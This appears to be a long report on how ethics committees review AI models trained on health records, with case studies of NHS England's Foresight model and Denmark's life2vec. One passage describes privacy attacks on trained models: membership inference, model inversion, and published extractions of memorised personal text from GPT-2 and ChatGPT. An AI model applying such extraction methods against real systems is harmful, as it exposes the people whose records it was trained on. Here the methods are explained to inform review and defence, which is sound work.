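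An insurer's expected cost for a one-year policy that pays $100,000 is the applicant's probability of dying that year multiplied by $100,000. An applicant with a 0.2% chance of dying would pay $200, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. If the model wrongly estimates her risk at 0.3%, perhaps because the records of people like her were incomplete, she pays $300. Another applicant, whose risk the model correctly estimates at 1%, pays $1,000, which he may not be able to afford. A more accurate model does not settle whether the sick should pay more for life insurance, because that is a question about how a society shares risk.

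Neither applicant's price depends much on whether their own record was among the 20 million, so strict privacy protection for the people in the data would not prevent this harm. Banning the use of the model in insurance pricing would not protect those people if the released model exposed their records.

### What a released model can reveal

A trained model can expose personal data, though the risk varies greatly between models. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* (Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues, 2023) examines the secure computer systems in which approved researchers analyse British health records without taking them away. Staff can check a table or graph before it leaves the system, but they cannot easily tell whether personal data are hidden in a model's parameters.

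A model can reveal its training data in several ways. If the team fits the model too closely to the data, its parameters may correspond to particular records. A dishonest researcher could also hide records in the parameters. In a membership inference attack, an outsider who already has someone's record tries to learn whether it was in the training data. Training lowers the model's error, called the loss, on the records it uses, so an unusually low loss on one record suggests that the team trained on it. Knowing this would reveal little in the insurance example, where the data cover much of the population, but it could reveal a diagnosis if the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic. In model inversion, the attacker combines the model's outputs with known facts about a person to infer an unknown one.

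Researchers have measured leakage of training data mainly in language models, which can repeat text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text, word for word, from OpenAI's GPT-2. Some contained names, telephone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages. These results show that widely used systems can leak training text. They do not give a leakage rate for newer models, or for a model that returns only a probability of death and so has far fewer ways to repeat a record.

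A team can limit the leakage, though this usually makes the model less accurate. One method, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the result much. The basic form guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where the team chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. An IRB could ask whether the team has used such a method, what ε it chose, and whether anyone has tried to attack the model before its release.

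When Kerasidou and colleagues wrote, it was unsettled in Britain whether a model can itself count as personal data. If it does, data protection law continues to apply to it after release. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. Kerasidou and colleagues note that a model may become more revealing when someone later combines it with other data, which reviewers cannot foresee in a single review before the project. They suggest further ethics checks after development and at release, but admit that these would need considerably more resources.

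An IRB may certainly consider leakage. The people at risk are its own human subjects, and the rule requires adequate protection of their privacy. The harm comes from the release of their information, not from the application of general knowledge. The position for the whole example is roughly this:

| Harm | Who suffers it | May an IRB consider it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the stored records | People in the data | Yes |
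| The released model reveals a record | People in the data | Yes |
| Publication stigmatises a group as likely to die young | Members of the group, in the data or not | Yes on the narrow reading, if the risk is more than minimal; probably not on the wide one |
| An insurer overcharges applicants because the model is biased | People later scored | Probably not on either reading, unless the IRB treats "should not" as advice |
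| An insurer charges sick applicants more because the model is accurate | People later scored | Probably not, for the same reason |

The answer for insurance might change if an insurer were a partner in the project and the research plan described the pricing, because the use would then be neither speculative nor distant. An IRB that followed SACHRP's test could reasonably consider it, although one that took the wide reading would still refuse to.

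### The argument for weighing downstream use

The argument that ethics committees should weigh harm from downstream use has four premises:

1. Some of the harm is foreseeable when the committee reviews the project.
2. The committee is able to judge it.
3. Refusing or amending the project would reduce it.
4. Nobody better placed will act.

A reviewer can foresee harm from a model without predicting a particular event. For example, anyone who reads a plan for a model that predicts mortality can guess that life insurers will be interested. This is a reply to the obvious objection that people forecast poorly. Few people can say how a model will be used in five years, and a committee that tries may stop useful work because of dangers that never appear.

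Sometimes the fault is already in the plan. Doerr and Meeder cite Obermeyer and colleagues' work on an algorithm that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its makers used past spending to measure need. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A reviewer could have asked before training whether spending was a good measure of need, though the question is easier to think of afterwards.

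The premise holds best for a model with one main purpose. A general language model may have thousands of uses, and listing them would do little to help a committee decide which to worry about. American rules also do not require anyone to compare a committee's predictions with what happened later, so its members have little chance to get better at predicting.

To judge such harm, a committee may need someone who understands the model and someone who understands insurance. In 1981, HHS dropped a proposal to have IRBs review whether a study's scientific methods were appropriate, because peer reviewers already did this. Boards can invite specialists, but members also have to decide what counts as harm. A reader who commented on Hurley's post recalled that some IRB staff at a PRIM&R meeting would have regarded research supporting gun control as harmful. A committee with such views could block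 a study because its members disliked the likely conclusion.

The same reader suggested a way around the clause. If the knowledge from a study is likely to hurt people, an IRB could give it a low or even negative "importance" without counting the harm as a risk. But the clause would then exclude almost nothing, and each board would have wide freedom to decide which knowledge the world is better without.

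Academic freedom is a serious objection. Scientists have generally been free to ask unwelcome questions, even when others might misuse the answers, and have relied on peer reviewers to weed out bad work. In the second part of her post for PRIM&R, Hurley replies that the public pays for much of this research and expects it to serve the public good. She thinks scientists can keep their freedom and still take some responsibility for the consequences, and she cites the government's oversight of dual-use biology as a precedent for reviewing possible misuse. Her reply is a convincing reason to make researchers think about downstream use and explain what they will do about it, but it does little to justify a veto on the research itself. A committee could respect the team's freedom to study mortality and publish its findings, and still object to the unrestricted release of the model.

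Critics also fear mission creep, in which a committee gradually takes on more duties and has less time for its main one. SACHRP took this seriously because IRBs already handle matters such as financial conflicts of interest and ethics training. To limit the extra work, it proposed that IRBs consider only serious and direct risks to non-subjects and rely on specialist bodies where they exist, such as biosafety committees. But these limits would exclude much of the harm that matters most for AI, because that harm usually happens only after someone else decides to use the model.

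How much harm a refusal would prevent depends on how likely insurers would be to use such a model without the project. The expected reduction is the harm from that use multiplied by the amount that refusal lowers its probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that insurers will use such a model if the project goes ahead. If they could build a similar model from their own claims data, the chance without the project might be 50%, and refusal would prevent only a sixth of the expected harm. If nobody else could get records of the same quality, the chance without the project might be 10%, and refusal would prevent five-sixths of it.

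So the objection that others will build the model anyway is strong when the training data are public web pages, but weaker when they are national health records. Refusal would also deprive doctors and patients of the model's benefits. It will often be better to amend the project, and the committee could ask the team to test the model on small groups, choose a better label, or keep the parameters on its own server and give access only to hospitals. A licence that forbids insurance pricing is less effective once the parameters are public, because the team cannot take them back from someone who ignores the licence.

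The reader who commented on Hurley's post gave a moral reply to the same objection, arguing that board members who approve a harmful study share responsibility for its results. That may be a good reason not to take part, but it does not show that fewer people would be harmed if they refused.

In the insurance example, the weakest of the four claims is that nobody better placed than an IRB will act. An insurance regulator can look at actual prices, compare groups of customers and change the rules for every insurer, including those that built their own models. An IRB has power over only one project and can only guess at prices that do not yet exist. The European Health Data Space also already forbids using its data to set a person's premiums.

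SACHRP concluded that many foreseeable harms of AI extend far beyond one institution and that the federal government could handle them better. If each institution made its own decisions, a careful institution might protect people nearby at the expense of people elsewhere. SACHRP wanted HHS to consider benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report a similar doubt about whether IRBs are the right bodies to handle these harms, and OHRP (2021) put the question on the agenda of a workshop on risks to third parties. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is one attempt to deal with such harm outside the IRB.

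But a better-placed body may not act, or may act only after people have been hurt. Some uses have no regulator, and a model can cross borders more easily than a regulator's powers can. The argument therefore supports a limited duty to consider downstream harm better than a general one. A committee has good reason to consider such harm when the use is planned or obvious, the harm would be serious, and the team can still reduce it by changing its data, labels, tests or terms of release. It has much less reason to refuse a project because of distant effects on society that a legislature or regulator could address.

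American institutions could do some of this without a change to the Common Rule, by following the National Commission's 1978 suggestion. The IRB would approve the mortality model on the ordinary criteria and separately advise the university not to publish the parameters. University officials, who may reject research that the board has approved, could then allow the project only if access to the parameters is restricted. They could also ignore the advice, since the board's formal decision would not have considered the harm to insurance customers.

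## How committees handle AI projects, from interviews, surveys and their own procedures

The rules give ethics committees some scope to ask how a team will train a model and who may use it afterwards. The few studies of committees at work suggest that members seldom ask these questions and focus mostly on the data.

### Questions about the data and the model

Samuel, Chubb and Derrick (2021), in *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use*, interviewed 18 researchers, ten in Britain and eight in Canada, who used AI to study population health. Sixteen of them worked at least partly with existing datasets, as most training projects do. When the interviewers asked about research ethics, everyone talked at length about protecting data, and some talked about nothing else. Only two recalled a committee asking for information about the AI software. One researcher said committees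 wanted to know about data handling and consent, "but the AI piece, no". Another had no serious ethical concerns, mainly because the data were anonymised.

What a committee notices seems to depend on who its members are. One interviewee described a joint meeting where a medical and a behavioural committee discussed a proposal. The behavioural members were nervous because the project reminded them of Big Brother, but the medical members saw no problem, since nobody was getting an experimental drug.

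Most researchers acknowledged that committees lacked expertise in AI, but many did not mind. One argued that the difference between two algorithms rarely matters to an ethics committee unless someone will use the output to make decisions, and that such decisions were probably outside its remit. This is a reasonable argument about choosing between similar methods, but it is less convincing when the question is what the model learns to predict. The hospital algorithm that used past spending as a measure of need would have underestimated Black patients' illness with almost any fitting method. A few interviewees, though, thought committees approved AI studies with less scrutiny than conventional ones because members did not understand them.

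The same researchers worried more about the later use of their models than about the research itself. All felt some responsibility for that use, but they described few rewards for acting on it. Funders and journals preferred new methods to the dull work of validating old ones, and some journals published models that nobody had validated. One researcher said no one would take responsibility if doing so was voluntary.

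These are researchers' recollections rather than committee minutes, so a committee may have discussed the software without the applicant knowing. The interviewees were also volunteers, and they spoke before chatbots came into wide use. Samuel and colleagues suggest that researchers came to equate ethics with data protection because committees concentrated on it. The influence could also run the other way, since members have little else to ask about if applicants write only about data.

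Advice to committees was also scarce. Ienca, Ferretti and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations for ethics review of big data health research*, searched five databases and analysed 263 works on big data in medicine published before mid-September 2017. Privacy and confidentiality came up 146 times, informed consent 49 times, and fairness and justice 34 times. Only 13% of the works, or about 35, made specific recommendations for ethics committees, and five of those used empirical methods. The review covered works in four languages and did not assess their quality. It is too old to describe the advice available now, but many current committee members learned the job when these were the works available to them.

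### What members can judge for themselves

The most detailed recent evidence from committees comes from Tanzania. For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 15 committee members and the heads of ten committees' secretariats between October 2023 and June 2024. The 15 committee members included five doctors, three lawyers and one information technologist. Tanzania has 17 registered health research committees, of which fewer than ten consistently work at full capacity.

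The head of one secretariat said that staff could check whether the forms were complete but could not judge an algorithm's fairness or bias. Another called monitoring AI research after approval "nearly impossible" with the staff and money available. The committees often sent AI projects to outside experts, and projects piled up when those experts were busy. Committees had no systems for validating datasets. One tracked its projects in a database not designed for such studies, so updates came late and files sometimes went missing.

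Many of these problems have little to do with AI. One member said some applications went unreviewed for two or three months because of a lack of money. Another said their committee could not meet regularly without funds for members' stipends. A committee that cannot afford to meet will not review a drug trial well either, and training its members in machine learning would not fix that. The interviews do not show how often the committees saw AI projects, or whether a weak review led to harm. Richer universities may have better databases and more computer scientists, though the British and Canadian interviews suggest that committees there don't always consult those scientists.

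Ethics training has been slow to cover AI. After committee members told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they lacked materials on AI, it wrote six fictional applications for them to practise on. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* cites a 2017 review that listed 66 empirical studies and 106 ethics courses, none of which offered targeted training on AI in healthcare. According to *Artificial intelligence in neurology, ethics, recent guideline, and law*, an Indian guideline calls for committees that regularly review AI to include experts in AI and law, and for members to train continually in data analytics and machine learning.

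A committee may not feel that it needs someone who can read a model's test results. In *From "critical" to "not needed"*, Barnett, White and Collyer investigated whether Australian ethics committees consulted qualified statisticians. Some people called statisticians critical, while another thought they were "not needed for 99.9% of applications". Statistics is much older than machine learning, and medical research has depended on it for decades. If committees still disagree about whether they need a statistician, they will probably not agree quickly on whether they need someone with that skill in machine learning.

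*Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* (Kusterbeck, 2026) reports a more encouraging study, which found that committees generally had enough expertise for most types of research but might need new members or consultants for complex or emerging fields. Many training projects would fall into those fields.

### Oxford reviews its own committee

The University of Oxford is one of the few institutions to have published an account of how it examined its own procedures for AI. Its central ethics committee, which sets policy and leaves individual applications to subcommittees, began to ask in 2023 whether its rules suited the growing number of AI projects. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes the half-day workshop that followed in March 2024. Four committee members and four researchers who had applied for approval came with prepared answers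 about what worked in the review process, what did not, and how to improve it. Other academics, from computer scientists to philosophers, then joined the discussion.

Participants broadly agreed that AI did not need a separate system of ethics review. The usual principles still applied, and existing committees were a good place to start. But participants worried that the process was too slow, since the best technique for a study might change between approval and the start of work. Some also feared that committees would treat every project that mentions AI as high-risk. A team that uses a model to help turn its findings into a work of art does not need the same review as one developing a diagnostic tool.

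The workshop made seven recommendations to Oxford. The first five were to work out which types of AI research are high-risk and which are low-risk, set up a specialist advisory panel, train committee members, develop clear explanations for participants, and keep a register of AI studies and the outcomes of their reviews. The last two were to try out and then evaluate a "rolling review", in which a committee returns to projects likely to change a lot as they go along.

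By the time the article appeared in December 2025, Oxford was setting up the panel and the register, considering training, and monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. Workshop participants were less able to turn concerns about AI research's energy use and wider effects on society into instructions for a committee. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders, data access committees and the bodies that approve new technologies may be better placed to deal with these.

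Everyone who wrote the article had attended the workshop and either worked at the university or had ties to it. They report opinions about the process rather than findings from past applications. The plan for a register suggests that Oxford had no systematic record of how its subcommittees had handled AI projects, so it could not easily have checked those opinions against the subcommittees' decisions.

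### How well committees work in general

Research ethics committees often disagree about ordinary research, so it would be unfair to expect more consistency from them on machine learning projects. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Lee Green and colleagues followed one observational study through the IRBs of 43 sites in the US Veterans Affairs health system, which all reviewed the same plan under the same federal regulations. One IRB exempted the study from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board and one rejected it as too risky. Canadian universities also share a national policy on research ethics, but *What's the protocol?* (Karram Stephenson, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes differences in how their committees apply it and in what applicants must submit.

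Some variation between committees is harmless, since one may know something about local patients that others do not. But when one board exempts a study and another rejects it, they can hardly both be right about the risk. Machine learning gives committees more to disagree about, such as whether the people in a dataset count as human subjects and whether "long-range effects" include a model's intended use.

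Committees also depend on applicants to tell the truth. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent three private IRBs a plan to test a fictitious medical device from a company it had invented. Two refused to approve the study, but the third approved it. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, and most applicants are genuine. But machine learning projects raise a similar problem, because most committees cannot check a team's claim that its records are de-identified or that its model does not memorise them.

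Review can also hinder research. University Affairs' *Beyond protection?* describes a survey of social scientists by Canadian researchers, who emailed 4,625 academics and received 620 answers. Of those who replied, 58% said that ethics review had deterred them from doing research, and more than half said that they had left out demographic variables such as sex, gender or race. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages may be too high for academics in general. But the omissions weaken the case that ethics review will make models fairer, because a team that leaves race out of its data to get through review more easily cannot later test whether its model works equally well for Black and white patients.

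Whether review reduces harm is much less clear. Robson, Pulchny and Gallagher-Mackay (2025) say in *The Ethics Dilemma* that there is limited data on the effectiveness of Canadian committees, and GAO found that American overseers had not assessed the effectiveness of committees there. Australia consulted researchers and committees in March and April 2025 on national quality standards and an accreditation scheme. These were still in development when the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing published *Quality Standards for HRECs and their Host Institutions* (2026).

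Researchers would have to compare similar projects that did and did not go through review, and then follow the people affected, to find out whether review changes outcomes. A smaller study could compare each team's first application with the approved version. Interviews cannot replace either study, because a researcher may remember a committee as a nuisance when it prevented a leak, or as helpful when it changed only the wording of a consent form. The small number of questions about software does not prove that patients came to harm, because many of the models may have been harmless or never been used outside the laboratory.

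### The new forms

Since about 2023, universities have been adding questions about AI to their applications. Emory University's IRB had a working group on AI and big data by November 2023 (*IRB Initiatives in the use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Carleton University's *Preliminary Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Research* (2024) requires researchers to disclose whether they use or develop AI at any stage of a study. NC State's form (2025), which is still mostly about data, requires applicants to list the identifiers that an AI tool will handle, the sensitivity of each, and the privacy laws that apply.

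Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) also has applicants explain risks from bias and from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The university says it expects the same of a review as before, but the form gives the IRB this information at the start. Australia's national health research council, the NHMRC, includes a set of questions for researchers and committees in its *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Royal Melbourne Hospital already requires applicants to answer them if their use of AI is not routine.

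Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires IRB review for any research that uses AI, whether or not it involves human subjects, which is unusually broad for an American institution. A team that downloads public photographs would have to apply there, although the Common Rule would probably let it go ahead without approval. But Marymount expects that most such projects may qualify for exemption, so many of these reviews could be brief.

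The MRCT Center, a research group at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital that works on clinical trials, has written a more detailed guide with WCG, a company that runs commercial IRBs. The people who drafted MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) included IRB staff, ethicists, and employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and drug companies. A reviewer works through seven questions:

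1. Is the project research?
2. Does it involve human subjects?
3. Is the AI there to help run the study, or is it the treatment or tool under test?
4. What is known about the algorithm and its intended use?
5. Has anyone analysed its risks?
6. Is the project exempt?
7. Does it pose more than minimal risk?

Most training projects would leave this process early. The kidney model was trained on records that the hospitals had de-identified, so its review would end at question 2. If the team used identifiable notes, the project would reach question 3, where neither answer fits well because nobody is yet testing the model on patients. Any project that qualifies for an exemption would then leave at question 6. The framework has a separate list of questions for early development, which it calls "discovery", but the appendix reminds reviewers to consider whether work at this stage is research on humans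 at all.

For projects that remain subject to review, the framework goes further than the regulations. It encourages IRBs to consider whether data are "linkable" to a person even when they count as de-identified. Reviewers should also check whether the training data represent the people on whom the model will be used. Even when the law permits a waiver of consent, they should consider whether a reasonable person would want to know about the project.

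The three stages of discovery, translation and deployment come from earlier work by Tamiko Eto and colleagues. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) want the amount of review to grow with a project's maturity and its possible effect on people. *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool*, a related checklist for reviewers by Eto, rates early exploratory work as lower-risk because it involves little contact with participants. That is correct for the people in the study, but the early stage may matter most for the people a model later affects, because the team chooses the data and the labels then.

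Eto reports that more than 23 institutions tested the checklist and that it raised reviewers' confidence by 21%. This is a rare attempt to measure a new procedure, but confident reviewers can still be wrong. A stronger test would give reviewers applications with known flaws and count how many of the flaws they found with and without the checklist.

### New Zealand's questions before training

New Zealand's National Ethics Advisory Committee asks researchers who use health data in AI to do much more of the work before training begins. Under its standards, before they prepare data or develop a model, researchers should explain where the data came from, how complete and representative they are, and how easily someone could re-identify a patient. They should justify their method and what it optimises, and identify protected attributes in the data. They should also explain how they will correct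 bias and validate the model, and who will be responsible for problems. Before deployment, they should explain how they will monitor and audit the model.

These standards also cover people outside the dataset. Researchers must ensure that the intended use is fair and meant to benefit New Zealanders, and consider whether it discriminates against groups. They must also be mindful of the need to consult Māori as partners. An American IRB that took the wide reading of the Common Rule would leave most of this out of its risk assessment.

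The standards include a scale for rating the risk of a medical model, from I (lowest) to IV, based on how serious the illness is and what doctors do with the output. The kidney model falls in category III if it directs the care of patients in a critical condition, but in category I if it only informs the care of patients in a serious but not critical condition. The model and its training data could be identical in both cases, so the team has to say what the model is for before a committee can judge it.

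A New Zealand committee that applied these standards would probably have asked why past spending was a good measure of a patient's need, because a team must justify what its model optimises. But many of the standards are worded as recommendations. Researchers "should" account for the items on the list, and a monitoring plan for models in live use is only strongly encouraged. A team could give plausible answers to every question and still build a biased model, especially if nobody on the committee could tell a good answer from a bad one.

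### One project at Emory

Emory has gone further than most universities in having a specialist review AI projects. Huang (2026) explains the procedure in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, a set of slides for research teams dated 13 August 2026. Huang has reviewed for the university's IRB since 2016 and serves as an AI expert reviewer, but says the slides are not official policy.

One of the examples is a language model that a team fine-tunes on clinical notes to predict the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. The team submits its research plan and a form on AI. If the form shows only conventional machine learning, the project goes through ordinary review, so a simple version of the kidney model might get no special attention. A fine-tuned language model counts as advanced AI and goes to screening. From the model application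 in the slides, the answers would be roughly these:

| Item on the form | Why it matters | This project |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Decides whether the project needs AI screening | Yes |
| Learning during the study | A changing model is harder to evaluate | No, the team locks it before analysis |
| Training across institutions | Data or model updates may reveal patients | No, the notes stay in one institution |
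| Keeping the trained model | Someone may extract or misuse what it has memorised | Yes, on a local server |
| Training on identifiable health information | The model may retain it | Yes |
| Returning outputs | Patients or doctors may act on them | No, only the research team sees the scores |
| Affecting decisions about participants | Errors could change someone's care | No |
| Sharing outside the team | Others may recover patient information | No |

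The screener then decides whether the project needs an expert. Huang recommends an expert in any of four situations: participants talk to a chatbot without a fixed script, AI influences their care or place in the study, AI can act on its own in ways that could affect participants or expose their data, or a team will distribute a model that may reveal the identifiable information it was trained on. The Alzheimer's model appears to meet none of these conditions. It was trained on identifiable notes, but the team will not distribute it. So the project could go to the IRB without an expert's opinion.

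An expert might still have been useful. The team in the example says it will fine-tune a "GPT-5.5-based model" on a server run by the institution. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, has generally not released the parameters of its main models and has run them on its own or its partners' computers. A reviewer who knew this would ask what the team was going to install, and whether the notes would have to be sent outside the institution. Someone who checked only that the answer was complete would probably miss the problem.

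If an expert reviews a project, the expert advises and the IRB decides. The IRB can require an approved computer system, limits on use, human oversight or changes to the consent form. Huang advises IRBs not to repeat security checks that the university's information security office has already done. In this example, the team promises to restrict access to the server, encrypt it, log its use and remove the notes from the training workspace afterwards. If the team wants to keep identifiers in the notes, the IRB must also address consent and health privacy law, as it would for any other study.

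The IRB would have little reason to ask whether the model works equally well for everyone. Under Huang's test, a problem with AI concerns the IRB only if it affects participants and could change what the board requires or decides. Errors in a retrospective study whose results nobody uses in care are "mainly scientific". The test keeps the IRB from doing a journal's peer review, but a team could also train a model mostly on white patients' notes without the board objecting. In New Zealand, the team should explain at this stage how representative its data are.

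Fairness could become an issue again if the team later wants to use the scores to choose patients for a trial or guide their treatment. Huang tells applicants to keep such plans separate from the present study and submit an amendment or new application for them. By then, the team will already have trained the model, and correcting the data may mean starting again. If the hospital instead adopts the model as part of ordinary care, that use may not count as research, and the IRB might never see the model again.

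A patient might also ask the team to remove her notes after training. The team can delete the notes, but the model's parameters will still reflect them unless the team retrains the model without them. Huang advises applicants to explain this limit in the consent form and not to promise retraining unless they can do it. But if the IRB has waived consent, the patient gets no form and may never learn that her notes were used.

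## What happened in particular training projects

The Alzheimer's model in Emory's slides is a teaching example, so it has no later history to check. Five real projects have public records that show how they got approval and who later objected. Foresight has the fullest record. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained this model on the health records of about 57 million people in England.

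### Foresight and its data

NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to an auto-complete function for medical timelines. A patient's history becomes a series of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions, and the model learns to predict the next one. As with the kidney model, the correct answers come from the patient's later record. The training data held more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, dated from November 2018 to December 2023. According to *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025), the team used Llama 2, a language model whose parameters Meta had published.

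The project's entry in a public register, HDR UK's *CCU078*, lists 29 datasets, including hospital care, deaths, mental health, maternity and medicines. (HDR UK is Health Data Research UK, a charity that helps researchers use health data.) *UK AI 2025* (2025), a slide deck about the project, mentions only eight, perhaps because it groups them differently. The dataset that caused the dispute came from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold the longest record of most patients' health. The NHS had begun collecting these records in 2020, only for purposes related to Covid-19.

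The NHS removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers from the records. The team worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system that neither the records nor the trained model may leave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to either. Many patients had no way to refuse. *Health Data Research Uk projects*, a copy of the NHS's register made by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, shows that the NHS did not apply patients' opt-outs to this programme because it did not regard the data as identifiable. The GP dataset excluded patients who had told their GP not to share their records for such purposes.

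### Who approved Foresight

Foresight was one project in a larger programme on Covid-19 and heart disease, run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is part of HDR UK. According to papers by the programme's researchers, an NHS research ethics committee in Newcastle and North Tyneside approved the whole programme in 2020, about three years before Foresight began. There is no public sign that the committee considered Foresight separately, and British rules would not normally have required a separate review.

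*Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to a question in Parliament, describes the next step, which was access to the data. NHS Digital, which later merged into NHS England, signed a data sharing agreement with a group of universities. Its independent advisers reviewed the agreement on eight dates between June 2020 and November 2022, and a separate group representing GPs gave advice in June 2020 and July 2021. Neither group reviewed individual projects. The agreement let the universities approve those themselves, as long as the programme's oversight committee, which included someone from the NHS, agreed to each one.

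That committee approved Foresight. The register gives 22 December 2023 as both the latest approval date and the date of access to the data. Members of the public also took part. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* quotes one who helped to review and approve the project and found its focus on transparency encouraging. No published record shows what the committee or its public members asked the team.

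NHS England received a list of the programme's projects every quarter, and the April 2025 list included Foresight. But NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (AGD), which had replaced the earlier independent advisers, seems to have first discussed the model on 15 May 2025, about a week after the public announcement. The *AGD minutes* (2025) for that day call the use of data "novel" and report that staff were still working out how to govern such projects.

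### The gap in the chain

Reviewers outside the programme had approved a general plan, and only the programme's own committee had to decide whether Foresight fitted it. The hard question was whether Foresight was Covid-19 research. Its title mentions the pandemic, and the register entry says such a model could help doctors decide whom to vaccinate first in the next pandemic. But the entry also promises "a single model for all diseases in all individuals". A GP who agreed in 2020 to share records for the emergency would probably not have expected that.

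On 12 June 2025, the Advisory Group for Data applied the Covid-19 test to the programme's last eight projects, which the universities were already reviewing. It supported four (NHS England, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*, 2025). It did not support the other four, because Covid-19 was not central enough to them or their purpose was too broad. Members could not tell from the papers exactly which datasets any of the eight would use. They asked whether any of the projects involved AI, and advised the universities to find out what people would use the resulting models for after the projects ended. Committees had seldom asked the British and Canadian researchers whom Samuel and colleagues interviewed anything like this.

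The group never ruled on Foresight, so nobody knows whether it would have passed. In October, the group reconsidered two of the four projects, one on emergency dental visits and one on hospital use in the last year of life. The minutes, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), record that the researchers had revised both and that Covid-19 was now central enough to them. Outside review might likewise have led to a narrower version of Foresight, although a model that appeals mainly because it can predict almost anything is harder to narrow than a study of dental visits.

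### The pause and the two sides

The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) noticed Foresight only after it had been announced. Their joint committee on GP computing complained to NHS England and asked it to stop the project. NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025, and the news came out in early June. According to the 5 June minutes of its *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), NHS England's data protection office had begun a review, and the universities could start no new projects under the agreement.

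David Wrigley of the BMA said in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that GPs had not known that data collected for Covid-19 research was training an AI model, and that it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct process. RCGP (2025) was concerned that the project had used the data beyond its scope. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and the college feared that patients would stop trusting GPs. Neither Wrigley nor the college alleged that anyone had leaked a record.

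NHS England replied that privacy was central to the project and that strict controls kept the data secure. There is a fair case for how the programme approved Foresight. The agreement openly gave the universities power to approve projects, both universities that built Foresight were parties to it, and an NHS representative sat on the committee. The project was also on a public list. The GPs' representatives had advised on the agreement twice, but the second time was more than two years before Foresight's approval, and they were very unlikely to have been considering a generative model.

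medConfidential took a harsher view in a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that the programme had in effect marked its own homework and that the project probably broke the law. It points out that the NHS register entry for the agreement forbids sub-licensing. That may not settle much, since a university that is already party to an agreement needs no sub-licence for its own project. The complaint also says that the advisory group rejected most of the eight later projects, when it rejected half. Yet medConfidential accepts that the team could have done the same work safely through the normal process.

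The two sides also disagreed about whether the data were anonymous. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. Their birth dates are probably unique to her, and anyone who recognises them can read the rest of her linked record. Foresight's training data covered only about five years, so few women would have three births in it, but a series of hospital visits could be just as distinctive. According to DESIblitz, Michael Chapman, who oversaw the data for the NHS, conceded to reporters that with rich health data it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could be identified. This is a reason to keep the data and the model in a secure system, as NHS England did, but it does not show that anyone was identified.

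The British Heart Foundation also claimed that the model could make unbiased predictions because the data covered the whole population. But a model trained on data from everyone can still be biased. More complete spending records, for example, would not have made the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied fairer. The Foresight team was more careful in its summary, and promised to look for signs of bias and test the model on different ethnic groups. The team had not published results on the model's performance when the dispute began.

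### After the pause

Little has been made public since. NHS England's web page, last edited in July 2025, still described the project as paused. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) record that an official updated the advisory group on Foresight in a confidential session on 7 August. Someone then asked the regulator for its correspondence with NHS England about the model. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), a log entry dated 26 September, records that the regulator withheld part of the information. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published result of the data protection review and no announcement that the project has restarted.

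The rules for similar work have moved in two directions. OpenSAFELY, another platform for research on GP records, has begun to accept projects unrelated to Covid-19. A GP advisory group and the Advisory Group for Data both review each of those projects, according to notes of the platform's oversight board meeting in January 2026 (OpenSAFELY, 2026). This would close the gap in review that Foresight went through. In February, however, the government reduced GPs' role in another area. According to UK Biobank (2026), NHS England may now pass on the coded GP records of people who have joined a research cohort and consented, and GPs no longer bear responsibility or liability for the sharing.

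### life2vec and Delphi-2M

Danish researchers had built a similar model, life2vec, with much less controversy. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), by Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues, describes how they used national registers that cover about six million people. The registers record diagnoses as well as jobs, income and place of residence. One task was to predict whether a person aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years, so life2vec closely resembles the mortality model in the insurance example.

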